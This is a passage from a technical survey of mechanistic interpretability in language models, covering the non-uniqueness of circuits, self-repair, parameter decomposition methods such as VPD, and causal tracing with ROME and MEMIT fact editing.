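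Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text in several model families. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such self-repair. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

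Self-repair can occur without a second copy of the ablated head. Before computing its output, a language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that a head is unimportant, that another part duplicates it, or that rescaling has hidden the loss.

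### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of networks small enough for them to test every candidate explanation. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and then applied two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

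The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and called it perfect if it made no errors. They then looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit, where an interpretation labels every neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations and the labels of the neurons that feed it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

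The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", and looks for groups of neurons that play the roles of its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted a mapping from steps to neurons as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

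Many interpretations of a circuit differ only in the cut-off between "false" and "true". If a neuron's activation equals the number of inputs that are 1, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. In one of the trained circuits, one neuron could be either a NAND gate (false only if both inputs are 1) or a NOR gate (true only if both are 0). This ambiguity is about what a neuron computes rather than where the computation happens, so the 85 circuits and 159 mappings matter more for localization than the 45,543 interpretations.

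Larger networks had many more explanations. When the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference.

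Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they searched only its last layers, which had 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Do the criteria create the multiplicity?

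A perfect circuit for XOR has to give the right answer on only four combinations of inputs. There are only 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to those combinations, so a circuit could easily pass by coincidence. A perfect circuit also need not be minimal. If six connections can be added to a minimal circuit in any combination without changing its answers, that gives 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits, so 85 perfect circuits may represent far fewer separate locations. A circuit that works when everything else is removed may not work the same way inside the intact network, as the backup neuron B illustrates.

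In further experiments by Méloux and colleagues, adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000 and left the number of mappings almost unchanged. Training to a lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of circuits. Some untrained networks happened to compute a logic gate, and these also had multiple explanations. The criteria thus seem easy to satisfy, even for a network that has learned nothing, and more careful training does not make them much more selective.

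*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar experiments on small networks. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2's name task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their search selects edges, which are connections between components, and penalizes those that earlier circuits already use. They set all edges outside each circuit to zero, so the circuit had to work alone.

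Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the network's roughly 32,500 edges.

The 96 edges that the two circuits share may be important. When Chen and colleagues ran only the edges outside the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, about chance, even though those edges include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. Either the second circuit depends on some of the shared edges, or the many edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

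Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found by repeated searches. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. The head receives no information for deciding which words to attend to, so it weighs all the words equally. A name that occurs twice then counts double, and this shortcut may be all that the three edges use to tell the names apart.

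In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. No single edge is necessary, and each pair is a blocking set. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, the new circuits averaged only 52.3%. But they found working circuits without the three edges when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, so whether the core is necessary depends on which sentences define the capability. With a fixed order, the correct name is always in the same position, so these circuits could use a rule that fails on the full task.

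*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard workflow averages importance scores over all examples and returns one circuit. This hides any differences in how the model processes those examples.

Chen and colleagues also argue that if each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, different sets of edges can have nearly the same total, just as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8. Such coincidences seem likely in a large network because it has so many possible sets. Their theorem assumes that two sets with matching totals and little overlap exist, and concludes that both preserve the model's answers. It also assumes that the effects of edges are additive, which is doubtful for a circuit that leaves out about 96% of the edges.

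### Interchangeable edges around a shared core

Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, instead ran the same search on slightly different inputs. In their task, a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to copy the word that came next the first time. They used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

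The models seem to copy rare and common words by similar mechanisms, even where the circuits found for them differ in most of their edges. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range had on average 38.5% of their combined edges in common, and two from different ranges had 36.6%. The edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Edges that appeared for only one range helped on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own, depending on the model, and only 1–2% of these edges recurred in all repeated searches.

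The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but those found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

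These results suggest that a reported circuit is more defensible when researchers repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. The evaluation also has to match the claim. Many studies choose components and then keep all of their outgoing connections, which has raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. A high score obtained this way supports a claim about the components, but not about the connections between them.

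### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that recurs on every input may be part of the model's general machinery. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

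| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features on one model gave results similar to those for neurons. The claim "this is where the model does addition" requires a place that the model uses for addition generally and not for everything else. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks failed the second requirement, while neuron circuits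 failed the first.

Addition came closest. Ablating the components in its circuit that were not also in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

The circuit found for a task also depended on the method used to estimate importance. Two common methods gave circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. Under one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Differences between circuits found by different methods may therefore reflect the methods more than the tasks.

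### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers often report a group of neurons rather than a complete circuit. In a 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire described 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B that affect the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Without them, the model answers "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons changes little. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

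Yavuz wrote two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate answer, Simba, above the final answer, Scar.

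| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

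The full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets from the models' scores and did not check the text the models would generate. The groups worked on rephrased versions of their questions but had little effect on other questions. Part of the effect was just disruption, since patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer.

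Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the scores of the final and intermediate answers. Among the flipped questions, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had separate subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

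Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin is 2, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The measured effects were close to additive, so the number of sufficient subsets may depend mainly on how near the model was to changing its answer. A finding that a group is unique should therefore be reported with the margin.

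### A group that passed the usual checks

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how a group of neurons can appear to store knowledge without storing any. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected the 12 neurons that most reduced the margin between the options when set to zero.

The group passed every standard test. Ablating it lowered the margin by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly. The result also held on rephrased questions, and ablating the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

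But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model needed these activations to answer well, but there was no evidence that they contained information about any particular capital.

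In a two-neuron example of this problem, one neuron is always 2, the other is 1 for the Paris question and 0 for the Stockholm question, and the model's score for Paris is their product. Setting either neuron to zero removes the preference for Paris. Replacing each neuron's value with the one it has on the Stockholm question leaves the first at 2 and changes the second to 0, so only the second replacement has an effect. Comparing the two with random neurons cannot reveal this difference, because both matter more than random ones. Yavuz therefore recommends also reporting the effect of replacing neurons' values with those from other questions.

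### When one explanation is enough

One reply to this evidence is that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, rooted in the philosophy of science, on which explanations need only predict behaviour or help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, Goodfire's explanation succeeds if removing the neurons it identifies reliably changes the answer, whether or not removing another group would do the same.

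The reply is convincing for some purposes and not for others, because different uses require different facts about the set of sufficient circuits.

| Purpose | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Predict answers on inputs like those tested | Any one sufficient circuit |
| Change an answer | Any one group that changes it when patched |
| Remove a capability | A blocking set that also covers backups |
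| Explain how the network normally produces an answer | Evidence that excludes rival circuits and inactive backups |

Circuits A and B in the first example make the same predictions until someone ablates A. A researcher who believes that A alone produces the output will then wrongly expect the output to fail. So two circuits can be equivalent for prediction but not for ablation. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a poor comparison because physicists can translate one into the other, whereas A and B are different neurons that researchers can ablate separately.

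Several stricter criteria would reduce the number of acceptable circuits. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays close to the full network's when the other parts take any values that some allowed input could produce. Neither A alone nor B alone meets this criterion. For example, if the input is 0 and we set B to 1, its value on the other input, the output becomes 1 although A is 0. Only the pair {A, B} passes, so the answer is unique, but it includes every redundant copy. This is more useful to someone who wants to remove the capability, but in a large network with much redundancy, such a circuit may be too big to explain anything.

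Hadad and colleagues also define input-robust circuits, which must match the network throughout a continuous region around each test input. They proved both properties for image models using software for verifying neural networks. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods failed after tiny changes to the input. Input robustness makes predictions more trustworthy, but it can't be used to choose between redundant circuits, since A and B would both be input-robust.

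Another option is to require a circuit to reproduce all of the model's output probabilities rather than just its choice between two names. One of the search methods that Chen and colleagues tested does this in its original form. The least similar pair of circuits it found for the name task shared 34% of their combined edges. When the researchers replaced this target with one based only on the task's answers, that overlap fell to 6.4%, the circuits shrank from about 500 edges to about 320, and their accuracy rose slightly. Matching all the probabilities gives more reproducible circuits, but those circuits also cover parts of the output unrelated to the task.

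Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Under this theory, an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. That would serve the last purpose in the table, because a researcher would have to show that B is an inactive backup before excluding it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, because sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments and it is hard to dismiss an alternative that has just one more neuron.

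A researcher who wants to remove a capability can test directly whether a circuit is a blocking set. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the signals along each circuit's edges with signals from inputs that lacked the repeated sequence. Copying accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest, so each circuit was a blocking set, even though none was unique. But blocking one capability can also damage others. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating the heads and MLP blocks found for one task damaged other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits did.

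## Decomposing the weights into components

Since several tasks can share the same attention heads and MLP blocks, parameter decomposition does not take these as the parts. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length, called parameter components:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C.

A component can include small contributions from many neurons, heads and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. If a single component holds this knowledge, even if it involves neurons in several layers, deleting that component should change the output only where the network uses the fact.

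### Why the sum alone fixes nothing

Any lists of numbers can serve as the first C − 1 components, because the last one can be set to the weights minus their sum. Splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of a column u and a row vᵀ, narrows the choice only a little. The row determines which inputs the piece responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. With as many pieces as the rank of the matrix, any invertible recombination still gives the same sum, as it does for low-rank adapters.

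Using more pieces gives even more freedom. If we write a 2×2 matrix as a sum of three pieces, the first can be any rank-one matrix, because the remainder is another 2×2 matrix and always splits into two pieces.

Superposition makes the extra pieces necessary. The earlier layer that stored three features in two neurons has a weight matrix with columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Its rank is 2, so the singular value decomposition (SVD) returns at most two pieces, although the layer has three mechanisms, one for each feature. If we split the matrix into its three columns, an input with one feature needs only one piece. If we split it into its two rows, which is a valid SVD, the second and third features each need both pieces. If we choose the split that needs fewer pieces per input, we therefore get the columns.

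### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train components to meet four requirements:

1. The components sum to the network's weights.
2. As few of them as possible are necessary for each input.
3. Each component is simple.
4. Every set of components that includes the necessary ones gives the right output.

Without the third requirement, the whole network could count as one component. It sums to the weights, and each input needs only that one.

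The fourth requirement means the unnecessary components must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it with a fake decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. The decomposition has one component for each training input, built to give the right output on that input, and one more that makes the components sum to the original weights.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and three training inputs. Its fake components are 2, 2, 2 and −4, which sum to 2. We keep only the first component for the first input, only the second for the second input, and so on. Every output is right and every input needs only one component, but the decomposition repeats the weight once per input. For the first input, the unnecessary components are 2, 2 and −4. They cancel, so removing all three leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the −4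 triples it. The fourth requirement rules out this decomposition.

### Three versions of the method

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept the *k* most important, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of compute, and the results depended heavily on the choice of *k*.

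*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced whole components with rank-one pieces of individual matrices. It also replaced the gradient estimates and the fixed *k* with a learned function that predicts which pieces the network needs for a given input, and tested those predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, also searches for the removals that do the most damage. It was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

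### How VPD works

VPD starts by writing each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. Training pushes Δ towards zero.

A second neural network reads the model's activations and predicts a causal importance *g* for each piece at each position in a text. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the piece should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the model needs all of it. VPD then multiplies each piece by

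m = g + (1 − g)r,

where *r* is between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with *g* = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. VPD compares the output of this altered model with the original using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ideally the divergence would be near zero for every choice of *r*. Nobody can test every choice, so VPD draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts *r* to make the divergence as large as possible.

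The adversarial search matters because random choices rarely produce the worst combinations. Suppose 100 unnecessary pieces each shift the score of a token, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Random values of *r* typically leave a total shift of about 0.3. An adversary that keeps every positive piece and deletes every negative one produces a shift of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find removals that made the model worse than random guessing.

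But testing with an unrestricted adversary is too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms always interfere slightly with active ones, and an adversary can add up this interference even if the decomposition is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate VPD with an adversary that must use the same removals for every text in a batch. If the interference has different signs in different texts, no single set of removals can exploit it in all of them, but the adversary can still expose a systematic flaw.

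Two penalties complete the training loss. The first pushes every *g* towards zero, so that few pieces count as necessary. The second encourages splitting pieces that combine unrelated mechanisms. The simplicity requirement allows such combinations, because if two mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ is still a single rank-one piece. If the model never uses both mechanisms at once, splitting that piece would not reduce the number of necessary pieces either. The second penalty therefore grows more than proportionally with how often a piece is necessary. In a batch of 1,024 positions, it is 4.5 for one piece that is necessary at 512 of them, and 4.0 in total for two pieces necessary at 256 each.

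These requirements depend less on arbitrary coordinates than the SVD does. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes each rank-one piece correspondingly but keeps it rank-one, and every choice of removals gives the same output as it did before the rescaling. Only the penalty on Δ depends on the scale of the weights.

### Recovering known mechanisms

The first tests used a toy model of superposition that compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its mechanisms should be the columns of its weight matrix, one for each input feature. The table shows how closely the two earlier methods recovered these columns.

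| Method | Features and dimensions | Average cosine similarity to the true columns | Length relative to the true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| Attribution-based | 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| Stochastic | 5 in 2 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Stochastic | 40 in 10 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

In the smaller model, the stochastic method used only five of the 20 available pieces, and it found the same solution from different random seeds. The columns are therefore identifiable in practice here, apart from their order.

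Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the model. The method used two pieces for the 2×2 identity and ten for the 10×10 one, so it added no extra mechanisms. But almost every input needs all the pieces of the identity, whichever axes the pieces follow. The requirements therefore identify the matrix as one block but do little to determine the pieces inside it.

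Another toy model had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The stochastic method split the neurons' input weights into 100 pieces, one for each function. It split the output weights into 50 pieces that were all active together, so it treated the output weights as a single block. The attribution-based method had found about 100 separate components in the output weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did not know in advance which answer was right. They concluded that the block was correct and blamed the earlier result on a poor choice of *k*. Their reasons included cleaner reconstruction and agreement with unpublished theory. But the experiment is not an independent test of recovery, because they used the decomposition to help decide what the true mechanisms were. In versions of this model with two and three layers of neurons, the results also varied with the random seed.

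*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer. The model had to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat the token that followed it. In the expected mechanism, the first layer marks the token after the special one, and the second layer retrieves it. The decomposition recovered both steps, using one piece in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

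Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little data, most components are unnecessary, and training can write a new computation into them instead of finding the one GPT-2 uses. They reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the altered layers still had to work with original ones.

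### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever necessary. An average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text.

The pieces reproduced the model's behaviour only approximately. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, compared with 2.84 with random removals and 2.94 when only the pieces with a causal importance above zero remained. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training. Adversarially chosen removals did far more damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes the any-combination requirement as only partially satisfied.

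Even so, VPD found one query piece and one key piece that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of the model's second layer. Removing the interaction between them destroyed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An analysis of single heads could miss this mechanism, because one head in the layer attends mostly to the previous token and is the obvious location for that behaviour.

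### Do larger decompositions split the pieces?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders. A transcoder is a small network that takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

To measure splitting, they compared small and large decompositions of the same model and counted two pieces as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a transcoder with about 4,000 entries, 57.0% of the features had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% when the number of available pieces also grew eightfold.

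The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD's output vectors differ so much between runs that many pieces probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. Better evidence is that VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at all four sizes tested, whereas transcoders used nearly all the entries available to them. The requirements explain this difference, because if VPD replaced one piece with several narrow copies, leaving the unused copies on would make the output too large, as in the lookup table.

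### Agreement between seeds

The pieces can change between runs even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds, matched each piece with the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average similarity | At initialization |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output vectors (u) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD input vectors (v) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
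| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD pieces grouped into components | 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 | – |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 | – |

The figure for rank-one pieces is low partly because of how cosine similarity works for matrices. If we treat two pieces as long lists of numbers, then

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′).

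The product of 0.48 and 0.52 is 0.25, close to the measured 0.28. A pair of pieces that scored 0.7 in both vectors, just meeting the threshold used for sparse autoencoders, would score only 0.49 overall. Comparing 0.28 with the transcoders' 0.81 would therefore be misleading, and 0.48 is a fairer figure to use.

The average for whole pieces need not equal the product of the averages for u and v. A whole piece must match in both vectors at once, whereas the best matches for u and v separately can be in different pieces, which lowers the average for whole pieces. But that average rises if the pieces that recur well in one vector also recur well in the other. For example, if half the pieces scored 0.9 in both vectors and half scored 0.1 in both, each vector would average 0.5, giving a product of 0.25, but whole pieces would average 0.41. This second effect may explain why the measured value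 is slightly above the product.

VPD's low agreement may come mainly from its training target. When transcoders, like VPD, had to match only the model's final output, they agreed much less and scored slightly below VPD. Many different internal activations can lead to the same output, so matching every layer rules out more solutions. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to require VPD to match every layer because some of the activation is interference that has no effect on the output.

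Another possible explanation is that runs find the same blocks but choose different axes inside them, as the identity matrix allows. In the comments on the forum post *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of VPD's developers accepted that the method cannot separate two mechanisms that the model always uses together. If the choice of axes were the main reason for the disagreement, grouping the pieces into blocks should have raised the similarity a lot, but it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. This result is not conclusive, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and the grouping cannot join pieces that work together at different positions in a text.

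A better test would compare the subspaces that groups of pieces span, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did for sparse autoencoders.

### Using activations to choose the pieces

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use activations to narrow the choice. They train a sparse dictionary on the model's activations and let each feature switch one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the matrix's output, not just the model's final output.

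They compared the two methods on single matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which another piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | VPD | VPD trained to match the matrix's output as well | Pieces tied to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
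| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues also removed pieces to suppress chosen features. On Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces found by their own method was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for pieces found by VPD.

The pieces Cao and colleagues find are easier to interpret, but they are not trained to sum to the weights or to remain removable in combination. Cao and colleagues dropped the losses for both properties because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their interpretability and editing tests also do not measure whether a second run would find the same pieces. Since the pieces depend on a sparse dictionary, they may vary with the random seed, as sparse autoencoders do.

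### Is faithfulness more important than agreement?

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. Training may succeed so easily because many solutions are equally good, and there may also be a space of components that meet all their requirements. They consider agreement between seeds desirable, but they think faithfulness to the network's computation is probably closer to what researchers want.

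One argument for this ranking is that a method can give consistent results and still be wrong. The SVD, for example, is usually reproducible but can never find three mechanisms in a matrix of rank 2. Two faithful decompositions can also contain different pieces and still both correctly predict the effect of removing unnecessary ones.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one set of transcoders on the model's original activations, with the final output as the target. Replacing all four MLP blocks with these transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original activations, but by about 3 when each received activations that earlier transcoders had altered. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases.

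A faithful decomposition is enough to predict the effect of removing a piece, but not to justify calling that piece *the* location of a mechanism. One faithful decomposition might assign a grammatical rule to a single piece, while another divides it between two pieces that also do other work. Both could correctly predict the effects of removing their own pieces, even though they place the rule in different locations.

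The seed results also don't show that many equally faithful decompositions exist. VPD's pieces fail under strong adversarial search, so different runs may have stopped at different imperfect solutions.

### What would single out one decomposition

Repeated runs would be much stronger evidence if they all passed the same strict adversarial test and agreed with each other. The comparison should ignore the order of the pieces, how length is divided between u and v, and which axes are chosen within blocks that the model always uses as a whole. It should also include runs with different numbers of pieces, and runs on a network with random weights to show how much agreement the method produces by itself.

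A more direct test would be to train a second decomposition with an added penalty for resembling the first, much as Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit in GPT-2. If the second decomposition needed equally few pieces and passed the same removal tests, the first would have no special status. If every such rival needed more pieces or failed more of the removal tests, the first would be the best one by these criteria. It might still change with the training texts or the relative strength of the penalties, since the four requirements do not determine how much accuracy to give up for fewer pieces.

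## Causal tracing, fact editing and localized unlearning

Parameter decomposition divides up all of a network's weights at once. Most claims about where a language model stores facts come from a simpler procedure. Researchers find the layer or neurons that matter most for a fact, change the weights there, and check whether the model's answer changes. They first used it to rewrite single facts and later to remove whole areas of knowledge.

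### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". One run is normal. In another, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes the subject unrecognizable. The last run has the same noise, but the researcher restores the activation at one word and one layer to its value in the normal run. The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

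(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy),

where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.462, the score would be 0.5.

In practice, researchers restore five or ten adjacent layers at a time, so with a window of five, the score for layer 6 measures the effect of restoring layers 4 to 8 together. A high score does not show that a location is unique, since both nodes in the earlier two-pathway network would score 1.

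Averaged over many facts, the scores were highest in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this result. ROME treats the output matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k lists the activations of the block's neurons at the last word of the subject, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream. To change a fact, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

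W′ = W + (v* − Wk)aᵀ / (aᵀk).

Here a = C⁻¹k, and C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys in a large sample of text. This choice of a limits the effect on other keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*.

This calculation works for any W, even a matrix of random numbers. ROME needs only a key that distinguishes the subject from others and a layer whose output can still influence the answer. The edit can therefore succeed in a layer that stored no information about the fact.

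A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. ROME and MEMIT both edit layers selected using tracing scores averaged over many facts. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

### Do tracing scores predict where edits succeed?

Hase and colleagues tested the connection on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and compared the edit's success at each layer with the fact's tracing score there. They measured success as the increase in the probability of a chosen false answer, divided by the largest possible increase.

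At layer 6, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. Many facts had their highest scores outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues then used regression to find how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

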